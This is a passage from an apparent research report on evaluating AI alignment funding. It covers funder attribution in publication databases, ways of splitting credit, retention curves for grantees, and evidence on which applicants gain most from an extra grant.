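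| Database | Recall | Precision | Correct papers | Wrong papers | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 73% | 96% | 73 | 3 | 76 |
| OpenAlex | 64% | 95% | 64 | 3 | 67 |
| Dimensions | 60% | 86% | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Dimensions finds fewer of the funder's papers than OpenAlex but reports a higher count because it wrongly attributes more papers to the funder. These figures are averages over all funders, and the results would probably be worse for a small fund with an unfamiliar name.

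Databases also miss some funding statements altogether. Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding*, read papers that had no funding record in Web of Science. They found a funding statement in 24 of 150 papers from 2009 and in 8 of 150 from 2018.

The choice of database can matter more than refining the matching. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for British cancer research, the recall of funding data was 93% in Web of Science and 42% in PubMed, with precision of about 95% in both. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) reports that Crossref, a register where publishers deposit details of their papers, had correct funding data for only 27 of 40 papers. Some of the errors came from software that had mistaken an author's employer, or a company in a conflict-of-interest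 statement, for a funder.

### One paper with seven backers

Even perfect data doesn't settle which funder a paper should be attributed to when it has several. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much freedom people and AI models have when they judge which of two AI answers is better, a type of judgement developers use to train models. Its acknowledgements list six funders, including Apple, which paid for an author's fellowship. They also mention OpenAI, which provided credits to use GPT-4o.

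The table shows four ways to divide the credit for a paper. Full counting credits every funder with a whole paper. Fractional counting splits one paper equally, either among the funders or among the 11 separate grants and gifts. Lead-funder counting credits the whole paper to one funder, here the first listed funder from the first author's country.

| Backer | Full | Split by backer | Split by grant | Lead funder |
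|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish government | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Research Foundation Flanders (4 grants) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0 |
| European Research Council | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| US National Science Foundation (2 grants) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Apple | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| UK Economic and Social Research Council | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total, before rounding | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

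Full counting works for a funder that wants to know how many papers it had a part in, but if all seven funders of this paper used it, their reports would add up to seven papers instead of one. Fractional counting gives the right total, but it assumes that some free credits contributed as much as a research council did. The lead-funder rule is arbitrary here, because the first four authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. In reverse alphabetical order, Lucas Monteiro Paes of Harvard would have come first, and the credit would have gone to the US National Science Foundation.

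None of these rules measures additionality. Like the Shapley value, they give the same credit whether the paper needed every backer or could have gone ahead without any one of them. It can be hard to tell which is true, as with OpenAI's credits. Buyl and colleagues' experiments depended on GPT-4o to decide which answer better fitted each principle, but they might have been able to buy the same access or use another model.

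No alignment call appears among the seven entries in the acknowledgements, so researchers produced this alignment paper largely with general science funding. Counting such papers would give a rough idea of how much alignment research goes ahead without alignment funders.

### Company funding of AI research

The same method works on a large scale when the funders are well known. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The researchers took 78,333 funder names from the Scopus database. One person looked up the most common 5% of names, which made up 74% of mentions, and classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit. Merging variants such as "Google" and "Google Cloud" left 216 companies. The researchers then used software to search the remaining names for close matches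 to these companies.

Companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest had no recorded funder. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder.

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. That comparison is less reliable because the two groups had different citation thresholds for high impact. The percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers, so company-funded papers needed 570 citations and papers with other funding needed 893.

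They acknowledge several sources of error. When the reviewer couldn't find enough information about a funder, they recorded it as "no funding", so some company funders are missed. The software may have matched unrelated organisations. Scopus contains mistakes, and authors sometimes forget to name a funder or leave out free data and computing power.

Acknowledgements can also undercount research by frontier labs. Employees have little reason to thank their own employer for funding, so a paper written entirely inside a company can appear to have no funder. Gnewuch and colleagues note that their percentages are lower than those in studies based on authors' employers. An evaluator of alignment research would need to record both acknowledged funders and authors' employers.

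### Counts of AI safety papers

In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) made an early attempt to credit safety papers to organisations, to help donors assess those that work on the safety of transformative AI ("TAI"). They collected about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 and linked each one to any of 17 organisations that had employed an author or that the authors had thanked for funding. Organisations linked to the same paper got equal shares of the credit.

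The resulting count of output by organisation mixes employers and funders together. It also understates what some organisations contributed. BERI, which supports university researchers, didn't require them to acknowledge its help, and the research institute MIRI had stopped publishing by default. The count leaves out blog posts too. Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but Riedel and Deibel say the number would have risen if they had included posts.

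A commenter noticed that searching by organisation had favoured researchers with co-authors at the organisations searched. The database included a paper on robust image recognition that had co-authors at DeepMind. It left out another paper from the same year by the same first author, which had four times as many citations but no co-authors at DeepMind.

More recent collections are larger, but most don't count papers by funder. ETO's *AI safety* counts articles by their authors' institutions, including 646 from Carnegie Mellon University from 2019 to 2024. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, a post from 2026, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers with their authors, years and topics, but doesn't mention a field for funders. Adding one should be easy, since an AI model has already read the papers, but the evaluator should check how the model matches names. When Dalsgaard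 and colleagues used language models to check their matches, the models tended to confuse organisations or give wrong answers confidently.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) compares grants with the number of papers in each research area but doesn't link grants to individual papers. It reports that interpretability received about 37 times the attention that its roughly $1m in grants would predict. Much of that gap may come from how grants are classified, since a grant for an organisation's general costs can pay for interpretability papers without counting as an interpretability grant. Companies such as Anthropic also pay their own interpretability researchers. The acknowledgements and employers listed in each paper could show who paid for it.

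### What acknowledgements leave out

Money often reaches researchers through an intermediary. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* warns that some money may appear twice in its table of funders, for instance when a fund called AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. If a grantee thanks only Manifund, the acknowledgement omits the original donor. If she thanks both, full counting credits the paper once to each funder, even though there was only one grant.

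Acknowledgements can leave out who provided stipends and computing power. A fellow may thank her mentor and training programme but not whoever paid her stipend. According to *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, each MATS fellow also gets $12,000 worth of computing. Buyl and colleagues thank a person for helping them access computing power but don't name the organisation that provided it.

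Forum posts rarely enter the databases that extract funding statements, and unpublished research has no acknowledgements. An evaluator who relies on acknowledgements will therefore undercount funders that support informal or confidential work.

Acknowledgements can also make a grant look more productive than it was. A researcher who needs results for a progress report can thank a new grant in a paper she had already finished. UK AISI announced the Alignment Project's winners in February 2026, so a paper that acknowledged the project in March would almost certainly describe earlier work. The evaluator should compare the date each paper first appeared online with the start of the grant, and check the earliest papers against dated drafts or code.

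### Influence on people the funder never paid

Even a complete list of a fund's papers would leave out its influence on everyone else's research. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) estimates the size of this influence for US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states add 25% to 100% to these awards, so firms there get extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising their technology is.

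Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the department's calls with the text of patents to work out which technologies each grant was meant to advance. They then tested whether total patenting worldwide rose more in the technologies that had received the extra money. For every patent by a grant recipient, other people produced about three more.

*The Economics of Science* (Myers, 2023), a set of lecture slides that covers the study, puts the total at 2.94 patents per $1m, of which recipients produced 0.75. The other 2.19 are spillovers. Tracing citations would miss about half of these, so an evaluator using that method would find about 1.8 of the 2.94 patents. Myers adds that relying on direct acknowledgements would give large underestimates.

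The proportion may differ for alignment, because researchers don't cite papers the way inventors cite patents. They also pick up ideas from conversations and forum posts, which are even harder to trace. Replicating the study would be difficult, since an evaluator would need to find alignment topics that received extra money for reasons unrelated to how promising they were.

### Building the list of outputs

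Acknowledgements are most useful for building the list of outputs that other methods need. An evaluator can check how complete the list is by comparing it with the grantees' own final reports. Suppose a search of acknowledgements finds 90 papers, the reports list 120, and 75 are on both lists. If the two sources miss papers independently, the estimated total is:

90 × 120 / 75 = 144

The two lists together contain 135 different papers, so about nine are missing from both. The real number is probably higher, because an obscure paper missing from one list is more likely to be missing from the other too.

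To compare funded and rejected applicants, the evaluator should search by researcher instead of by funder, because almost no papers by rejected applicants will name the fund. For the Alignment Project, the evaluator would collect the publications of all 800 or so applicants from before and after the call, then read the acknowledgements. If a rejected finalist has published the project she proposed, her acknowledgements may show which other funder paid for it.

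## Whether researchers stay with the topic after the grant ends

A dated list of a grantee's papers also shows how long she stayed with the topic. If a grant moves an economist into alignment and she goes back to auctions after two years, it has produced two years of alignment research, but it may produce thirty if she stays for the rest of her career.

The measured results below come from British science and American biomedicine. For alignment, the 2015 Future of Life Institute call is the best one to study, because its winners' names are public and their grants ended longest ago.

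### Drawing a retention curve

A retention curve, R(t), plots the share of grantees still publishing on the topic t years after their funding ends. It is hard to estimate because some grants ended too recently to tell whether their holders will stay with the topic.

Suppose ten researchers' grants ended two years ago and another ten's ended last year. After one year, eight of the first ten and seven of the second ten are still on the topic, so R(1) is 15/20, or 75%. Only the first group has reached the second year, and six of its remaining eight are still there, which is also 75%. The estimate for two years is therefore

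R(2) = 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%

Counting the seven recent stayers as having lasted two years would give 13/20, or 65%, while counting them as having left would give 6/20, or 30%. The multiplication, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, avoids both mistakes, but it is reliable only if recent grantees leave at the same rate as earlier ones did.

To work out what the funder has gained, the evaluator also needs N(t), the share of the same people who would have been working on the topic in year t without the grant:

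Extra years per person = extra years during the grant + the sum of R(t) − N(t) over later years

In this invented example, a funder pays ten economists £200,000 each to work on alignment for two years. None would have worked on it without the grant, so N(t) is zero. The evaluator follows them for five years after the grants end.

| Share of remaining researchers who stay each year | Later years of alignment work | Total years | Cost per year |
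|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | £100,000 |
| Half | 9.7 | 29.7 | £67,000 |
| 80% | 26.9 | 46.9 | £43,000 |
| All | 50 | 70 | £29,000 |

If two of the ten researchers would have moved into alignment anyway when the grants ended, the total in the 80% row falls by ten years and the cost rises to £54,000.

The table counts only the first funder's money and leaves out the cost of the later years. If each of those also costs £100,000, a year of alignment research costs £100,000 in every row, and retention only means that someone else pays for the later years. The later years cost alignment funders little when a university pays the economist's salary whatever she studies, although she then spends that time on alignment instead of economics.

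### British scientists after thematic grants

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 grants to British researchers in physics, engineering and bioscience. About 900 were thematic grants, on subjects the funder had prioritized, and the rest were open grants for researchers' own ideas. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study in a doctoral thesis, *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?* (Madsen, 2021), but the published abstract describes the same pattern.

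They sorted each grantee's papers into three groups: papers published before the grant, papers the grant produced, and later papers unrelated to it. They used citation links to assign every paper to one of 868 topics, then calculated the cosine similarity between the topic mixes of each pair of groups.

| Papers compared | Open grants | Thematic grants | Difference after matching (95% interval) |
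|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant and from the grant | 0.66 | 0.57 | −0.084 (−0.111 to −0.058) |
| Before the grant and after it | 0.75 | 0.74 | −0.021 (−0.041 to −0.002) |
| From the grant and after it | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.037 (−0.063 to −0.012) |

The first two columns of figures are simple averages across all grantees. For the last column, Madsen and Nielsen matched thematic grantees to open ones on seven characteristics, including earlier publications, career length, discipline and grant size. The matching left 5,184 grants.

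Thematic grantees changed topic more during the grant, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. After the grant, the difference fell to 0.021, a quarter of its earlier size. A second statistical model gave smaller differences, 0.055 during the grant and 0.015 afterwards, and the later difference was compatible with zero. Myers likewise found that NIH grantees' work became less similar to the call after the award.

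But part of the return to old topics may not be real, because the middle period contains only papers from the grant. For example, a researcher might always write 60% of her papers on batteries and 40% on magnets, and win a grant for batteries. The papers from the grant are all about batteries, so their similarity to her earlier work is 0.6/√(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.83. After the grant, the similarity returns to 1. She seems to have left her old topics and come back, although her mix of topics never changed.

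This problem affects both thematic and open grants, so the gap between the two groups of grantees is better evidence than the rebound both show. The problem may also help explain why RoRI, which looked at researchers' wider output in Norway and Switzerland, found no clear sign that targeted grants moved researchers further than open ones.

Matching also reduced the imbalance between the two groups only slightly, from 0.975 to 0.915 on a scale where 0 means they have the same mix of characteristics and 1 means they don't overlap at all. The study included only grantees with at least two papers in each period, which excludes anyone who stopped publishing when the money ran out. The results describe how far researchers who kept publishing returned to their old topics, so they can't provide a retention curve. They also don't show whether researchers who changed topic had moved towards the funder's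 theme or somewhere else.

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, cites this work, along with Myers and the Swedish study by Mancuso and Broström, as a sign that targeted funding moves researchers only temporarily. The Swedish results don't fit that description well, because the gap between applicants and non-applicants levelled off after about three years instead of closing. The 2026 paper supports the sociologist Gläser's earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. These people would probably stay longer, but they are also the most likely to have done the research without the grant.

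### When the next grant is late

Madsen and Nielsen followed the researchers who led the projects. The staff those researchers employ may have much less choice about whether to stay. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, 2024) studied what happened to laboratory staff when the NIH was late in renewing a grant. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings data, and used difference-in-differences to compare staff whose laboratories had funding interrupted with staff whose laboratories did not.

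In laboratories that depended on a single R01, the NIH's standard research grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised by 3 percentage points the chance that a staff member was later not working in the United States. Tham and colleagues describe this as a 40% increase. The 40% is relative to the rise in laboratories with uninterrupted funding, which people also leave. That rise must have been about 7 or 8 points.

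About half of the people who stopped working in the United States because of the funding gap seem to have left the country permanently. The effects were larger for doctoral students and postdocs. People affected by the gap who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had not stopped.

All these grants were eventually renewed, so the laboratories lost people because of a delay in funding. They would presumably lose more people if a grant ended without a successor, but the study doesn't measure that. A laboratory with a second grant can move a postdoc onto it for a few months, while one with a single grant may have to let her go.

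Some early alignment projects were at least as exposed to gaps in funding. AI Impacts, which studies when and how AI might reach human ability, received $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute to last until September 2015 and $49,310 from the 2015 call for the following year. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), the two grants together were enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. A delay between them could have left that researcher unpaid.

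A funder could offer bridge money to cover such gaps, but the NIH result suggests that this isn't an especially cheap way to keep people. If three months' pay costs £15,000 and a gap makes 3 more people in every hundred leave, the funder has to support about 33 people, for about £500,000, to keep one. The true cost is lower, because the funder also gets three months of work from each of the 33, and because the 3 in every hundred doesn't include people who leave research for other American jobs.

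In alignment, a postdoc who leaves a university for lack of money may join a safety team at a frontier lab, in which case she would leave her project but stay in the field.

### What is known about the 2015 grantees

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up on what the 2015 winners did after their grants ended. The closest is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), which its staff wrote a year and a half into the projects. That was too early to show whether researchers stayed with the topic, but the update includes judgements about who would have done the work anyway.

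Open Philanthropy thought nine of the projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the call, and another four were particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought eight other grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been "somewhat likely" to pursue similar projects anyway. Its staff had not evaluated the projects in depth and said they had low confidence in some of these judgements.

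The eight grants show why a high retention rate can mislead. People who were committed to the subject before the call will probably still be working on it ten years later, so a funder could take credit for careers it did not change. Other researchers never move to the topic. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" AI safety while continuing work the researchers would have done anyway. These researchers would appear to leave the topic as soon as they stopped using the funder's terms, although no alignment research would have stopped.

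The institute's payment schedule may also have made it harder for people to stay. Most projects were meant to last several years, but the structure of the institute's own funding forced it to pay for them through a series of one-year grants. Open Philanthropy concluded from grantees' comments that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan research and hire staff. Many of the three-year projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy said was less than the cost of one graduate student. Grants of that size could rarely have supported a whole team, so project leaders must often have had other money, which may have helped them continue.

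### Tracing them from public records

Anyone with enough time could draw the missing curve of how many grantees stay with the topic after their grants end. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reprints descriptions of the winning projects, and the institute's original announcement lists many of the grantees' names.

1. Choose the projects that meet a fixed definition of alignment research. The Future of Life Institute also funded work on the economic effects of AI, legal liability and autonomous weapons, and the people who did that work can't "stay" in a field they never joined.
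2. Find when each grant ended. Most projects were due to start by September 2015 and could last up to three years, so most should have finished by the autumn of 2018. AI Impacts' grant covered only one year.
3. Collect each person's papers, forum posts and jobs from about 2010 to the present.
4. Ask alignment researchers to judge blind which of the papers are about alignment.
5. Separate people who had worked on alignment before 2015 from newcomers, and draw a curve for each group.
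6. Mark anyone who later won more alignment money. The institute kept back $4m of the programme for the most promising areas, so some people may have stayed because a second grant paid them to.

The project descriptions already help with the fifth step. Benja Fallenstein's team was at MIRI, an institute that worked on alignment before the call, and wrote in its abstract that it would "continue our preliminary efforts" on two of the project's three main aims. If the team had stayed in the field, that would be weak evidence of the grant's effect. Thomas Dietterich, then president of a leading association of AI researchers, said that the grant would "launch work" on how AI systems can cope with situations their designers did not anticipate. If his earlier papers confirm that this work was new, his staying with the topic would be stronger evidence.

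Even if all 37 people qualified, an estimated retention rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, or 22 points with 20 people. Tracking only project leaders would also miss the students and postdocs they employed, whose names would have to come from the papers.

The same steps would work for Open Philanthropy's 2021 grantees and OpenAI's Superalignment grantees where their names are public, though they have had less time to leave the topic.

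### Staying in a field that is growing

A machine-learning researcher who won an alignment grant in 2015 may still work on alignment in 2026 because of the grant, or because the subject has since become popular and well funded. Retention alone doesn't show which. If 50% of the 2015 grant winners who were new to alignment now publish on it, and 30% of similar researchers who won nothing also do, the grants can account for at most about 20 percentage points, and less if the winners were already more interested in alignment.

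The names of the rejected applicants aren't public, but an evaluator could use signatories of the institute's January 2015 open letter as the comparison group instead. The letter called for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and many AI researchers signed it before the winners were chosen. The evaluator could match newcomers who won grants to signatories with similar publications who didn't. Both groups would have shown some interest in the subject, although signing a letter takes much less commitment than writing a proposal.

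The shape of the two curves would matter as well as the gap between them in 2026. If the grants brought people in early and the field's growth brought in everyone else, the gap should be widest around 2018 and then narrow. In that case, the call would have brought these researchers into alignment a few years sooner.

A comparison like this could also understate what the call achieved, because the call may have influenced people who didn't win grants. Open Philanthropy credited its grant with supporting a 2016 workshop at a major machine-learning conference. It also reported that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to the institute's in one of its own calls, though Open Philanthropy wasn't sure the 2015 call had led to this. If either the workshop or the new language drew other researchers into alignment, N(t)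 would include some of the call's own effect.

It is too early to tell whether researchers funded by the Alignment Project will stay with the topic. UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, and a two-year grant that began that spring will end in spring 2028. The first full year after the grant will end in 2029, and papers from that year may take another year or more to appear. Some of the Canadian grants could end in 2027, but there are only four.

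## Who gains most from one more grant

A funder with money for one more grant has to choose among people who would gain different amounts from it. The average result of its earlier grants may be a poor guide, because the next applicant on the list may differ from those ranked higher. An applicant's total output may also be a poor guide, because the people who produce the most may need the grant least.

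Here are three invented applicants for the same two-year alignment grant, in the order that reviewers who cared only about output would rank them.

| Applicant | Papers with the grant | Papers without it | Additional papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded senior group | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfunded junior researcher | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Newcomer from another field | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the funder pays for the top two, they publish 14 papers, but the grants add only four of these, an average of two each. The newcomer would publish only two papers with a third grant, but both would be additional, so that grant would add as much as the average of the first two. With money for just two grants, the funder would do best to leave out the senior group, whose grant would add only one paper. That assumes all papers are equally valuable. If the senior group's one additional paper is worth four of anyone else's,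 the group should come first.

### Researchers who already have money

The senior group in the example gains little because it has other money. The clearest evidence of this effect comes from biomedicine. Tham (2023) found in *Science, interrupted* that a late NIH renewal roughly halved spending over 16 months in laboratories with a single R01 grant, while laboratories with several R01s kept their spending stable.

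Tham and colleagues found the same pattern in staff losses. In laboratories with a single R01, a funding gap made doctoral students and postdocs 6.1 percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States. In laboratories with several R01s, a gap had no effect on employment or earnings, and the estimates were precise.

A late grant is not quite the same as a lost one, since even a laboratory with three grants may have to drop a project if one ends for good. Tham's estimates for publications were also too imprecise to show whether the delays affected research itself.

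Access to other money may also explain why some studies find that grants do more for younger researchers. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) describes two such studies. Arora and Gambardella found that NSF grants made no difference to American economists' later publications, except for a slight gain among younger ones. They suggested that experienced economists could find other funding or do the research anyway. In Argentina, where researchers had few other sources of funding, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that a grant added about one publication over five years, and more for younger scientists.

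Ghirelli and colleagues' own study doesn't show a clear advantage for early-career researchers. They followed 6,777 finalists for grants from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds all subjects, for up to nine years. Some had applied for Starting Grants, for early-career researchers, and others for Advanced Grants, for established ones. Using regression discontinuity, they found no significant overall gain in publications or citations from either type. Rejected applicants' papers acknowledged about as many funders as winners' papers did, which suggests that the rejected applicants had found other money, though not how much. Early-career researchers who reach the final of such a competition may have almost as many other sources of funding as established ones.

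### Spreading money or concentrating it

Other money also matters because each extra pound may achieve less than the one before. Suppose the number of papers a team publishes depends on its total funding, M, in units of £100,000:

Papers = 2 × √M

A junior researcher with £100,000 who wins another £300,000 goes from 2 papers to 4. A senior group with £1.6m that wins the same £300,000 goes from 8 papers to 8.7. The senior group would have to be about 2.8 times as productive as the junior researcher at every level of funding to gain as many papers from the grant. The case for concentrating money on a few groups therefore depends on whether the best groups are productive enough to offset the diminishing returns.

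*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers on this question. Nineteen of them examined how grant size relates to results. In 17 of these, larger grants were associated with no better results, worse results, or gains that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found better results with more money, but didn't check whether the gains tailed off.

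The amount of funding at which returns start to diminish varies widely. At one NIH institute, output rose only modestly once a laboratory had more than about $300,000, and fell above about $750,000. At another, returns began to diminish only for grants above about $4.5m.

This evidence favours spreading money, but it is weaker than the count of 17 out of 19 makes it look. Ten of the 24 studies in the review that related funding to performance used simple correlations. Large grants often pay for expensive kinds of research, so they may produce fewer papers per dollar without wasting money. Almost half of the 92 papers cover medicine, and more than half concern the United States or Canada.

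The arguments for concentrating or dispersing funding also apply differently to different kinds of alignment research. Supporters of concentration say that large grants pay for equipment and teams that small ones can't, which is a good argument for using large grants to fund experiments on large AI models. Supporters of dispersal say that more grants mean more independent attempts, and that leaders of large groups spend their time managing. Their case is stronger for theoretical work, where the main cost is a salary. But Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can also be too small, as many in the 2015 alignment call may have been.

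### Proposals just below the funding line

A funder that spreads its money further will fund proposals it would otherwise have rejected. The NIH did this in 2009, when an economic stimulus law gave it extra money to spend quickly. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared the new grants funded with this money to the other new grants at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute.

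| | Above the usual line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 458 | 165 |
| Median funding | $1.87m | $1.03m |
| Median length | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Publications by May 2014 | 3,895 | 996 |
| Median citation impact per $1m | 2.03 | 2.15 |

Citation impact counts a grant's papers, weighting each by how its citations compare with those of similar papers from the same year. The difference in citation impact per dollar was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.61), but that doesn't prove the groups were equal. Judging by the spread of results within each group, the grants below the line could have done anywhere from about 25% worse to 35% better.

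A larger study, *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014), did find a difference. It compared 2,790 stimulus projects from across the NIH with 9,866 regular ones, judging each by its most-cited paper. The stimulus projects had 13.8% fewer citations per dollar and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%, but they were no more likely to publish nothing. The two studies are compatible, since the results for the heart and lung grants don't rule out a 14% shortfall. Together they suggest that NIH reviewers could pick out better projects, but that quality didn't drop sharply at the funding line.

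Every project in both studies received a grant, so neither study measures additionality. They suggest that a funder would lose little by choosing among borderline proposals based on which ones need the money. Funding the next proposals on the ranked list might not accomplish this. After controlling for other project features, Park and colleagues found that stimulus grants were more likely than regular ones to go to teams with previous NIH funding.

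### Choosing among the runners-up

Some funders use a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. It is meant to help unusual proposals that one expert recognises as excellent but that get a low average score. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested whether a single enthusiastic reviewer's score is a good guide. The study uses real data, but from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR rather than from grant proposals. Wang took 10,625 rejected papers that had scores from at least two reviewers and ranked them in several ways.

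For example, one paper might score 5, 5 and 5 while another scores 8, 4 and 3. Both average 5, but only the second has a lone supporter. Wang measured lone support by the gap between the two highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. For each year and each ranking, Wang selected the top rejected papers, up to 10% of the number the conference had accepted. Each paper's outcome was its two-year citation rank among all that year's submissions. The table compares each ranking's selections with rejected papers picked at random.

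| Rule for choosing | Difference in citation percentile (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest single score | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Lone support | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

Papers with the best average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher than those with only one supporter. Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, but papers with the best average scores still ranked higher under three assumptions about the other 30%.

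The result is a reason to doubt that support from a single reviewer is useful on average, but it doesn't settle whether golden tickets work. A reviewer with only one ticket might choose a proposal based on knowledge that the scores don't capture. Golden tickets are also meant to find rare breakthroughs, which average citations can't measure. ARPA-E staff already favour proposals that divide reviewers, and this preference did not significantly worsen short-term results. Wang's study also isn't evidence against a lottery among near-tied proposals, because its random draw included papers that every reviewer disliked.

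The ranking could even mislead as a guide to additionality. The conference had rejected all these papers, so their citations show how well they did without acceptance. A high average score identified work that would succeed anyway (a high Y0). Acceptance might have done more for papers with lower average scores.

### The dispute over top performers

A study of applicants near the cutoff, like the one the 2026 audit proposed, would leave out the best participants. The commenter who had worked with ML4Good estimated very roughly that the three best participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The audit's author replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without the programme.

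Each could be right, depending on how much better the top participants are and how likely they were to enter anyway:

Additional value = value of the person's work × (1 − chance of entering anyway)

Suppose each of the top three goes on to do 10 units of useful work and each of the other 12 does 2. If the 12 each had a 40% chance of entering anyway, the programme adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units per person, or 14.4 across the 12. How much the programme adds through the top three depends on their own chance of entering anyway.

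| Top participants' chance of entering anyway | Units added by each | Units added by all three | Units added by the whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 21 | 35.4 |
| 60% | 4 | 12 | 26.4 |
| 90% | 1 | 3 | 17.4 |

A perfect study of the cutoff would find that a borderline participant adds 1.2 units. Multiplying that by 15 gives 18 units for the programme, which is about half the true figure if top participants have a 30% chance of entering anyway, and about two-thirds if they have a 60% chance. The objection is correct in those cases. At 90%, the estimate is almost exactly right, and a borderline participant adds more than a top one. The two add the same amount at 88%.

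The objection is harder to answer when people differ more in their impact. Another commenter imagined a group of 60 in which one person contributes half of the impact. Her work would be worth 59 times anyone else's, so the programme would add more through her than through a borderline participant unless she was about 99% certain to enter anyway. The programme can also add impact by bringing people in sooner. If a top participant does 2 units a year and enters a year early because of the programme, it adds 2 units even if she was certain to enter eventually.

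No one has measured these chances for alignment, but the ERC study offers some support for the view that top performers gain most. Ghirelli and colleagues used difference-in-differences to include winners far above the cutoff and found gains in publications after nine years. *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023), a summary by IZA, which published the study, reports that the gains were significant only for the top-ranked winners.

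There are reasons for caution about that result. Top-ranked winners differ more from the losers than borderline winners do, so difference-in-differences is less reliable for them. Ghirelli and colleagues also dropped losers who later won an ERC grant, which probably removed some of the strongest people from the comparison group. The estimates for lower-ranked winners were positive but uncertain, so the grants may have helped them too.

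The dispute matters less for the next grant than for the call as a whole. If the top applicants already have their grants, one more grant will go to someone near the cutoff, and a cutoff study estimates what that grant would add. The audit's author similarly said that such a study could help a programme decide whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but was not necessarily the best guide to whether the programme should exist.

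### Choosing among applicants to an alignment call

A funder could apply this evidence to an alignment call in five steps.

1. Use the reviewers' average score to remove weak proposals. The support for this comes from machine-learning papers and, less directly, from the NIH's stimulus grants, which are biomedical.
2. Among the remaining proposals, find out what other money each applicant has. The evidence that this matters most for staff is biomedical. It probably carries over to alignment groups that rely on one grant for salaries, but less well to those whose main cost is computing.
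3. Multiply the value of each proposal by the chance that it would not go ahead without the grant. This step is arithmetic and needs no biomedical evidence. A proposal worth 8 points with a 75% chance of going ahead anyway scores 2, while one worth 5 points with a 30% chance scores 3.5.
4. Make each grant large enough for the planned work, but don't assume that doubling it will double the results. Much of the evidence on grant size is biomedical.
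5. Don't use youth as a substitute for need. The evidence on career stage comes from economics, Argentine science and the ERC's mix of subjects, and it is inconsistent.

A junior researcher may also need a supervisor, and supervisors are scarce in the field. The best use of a grant to a well-funded senior group may therefore be to hire a junior researcher whom the group could not otherwise hire. In the opening example, this could raise the number of papers the grant adds from one to three or more.

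Newcomers from other fields are the hardest applicants to assess. The studies of grant size, late renewals and career stage mostly concern people working in their own fields, so they are weak evidence of how much useful alignment research an economist or a physicist would produce. A funder could start with a small grant and offer a larger one if the work goes well, but the first grant would be a poor test if it ended before the newcomer had time to learn the subject.

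Favouring applicants who have no other money will also lead some to hide the grants they have or put off applying for others until the funder has decided. The funder can check public grant databases and the acknowledgements in applicants' recent papers, though neither is complete.

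## Whether academic grants duplicate safety research at AI companies

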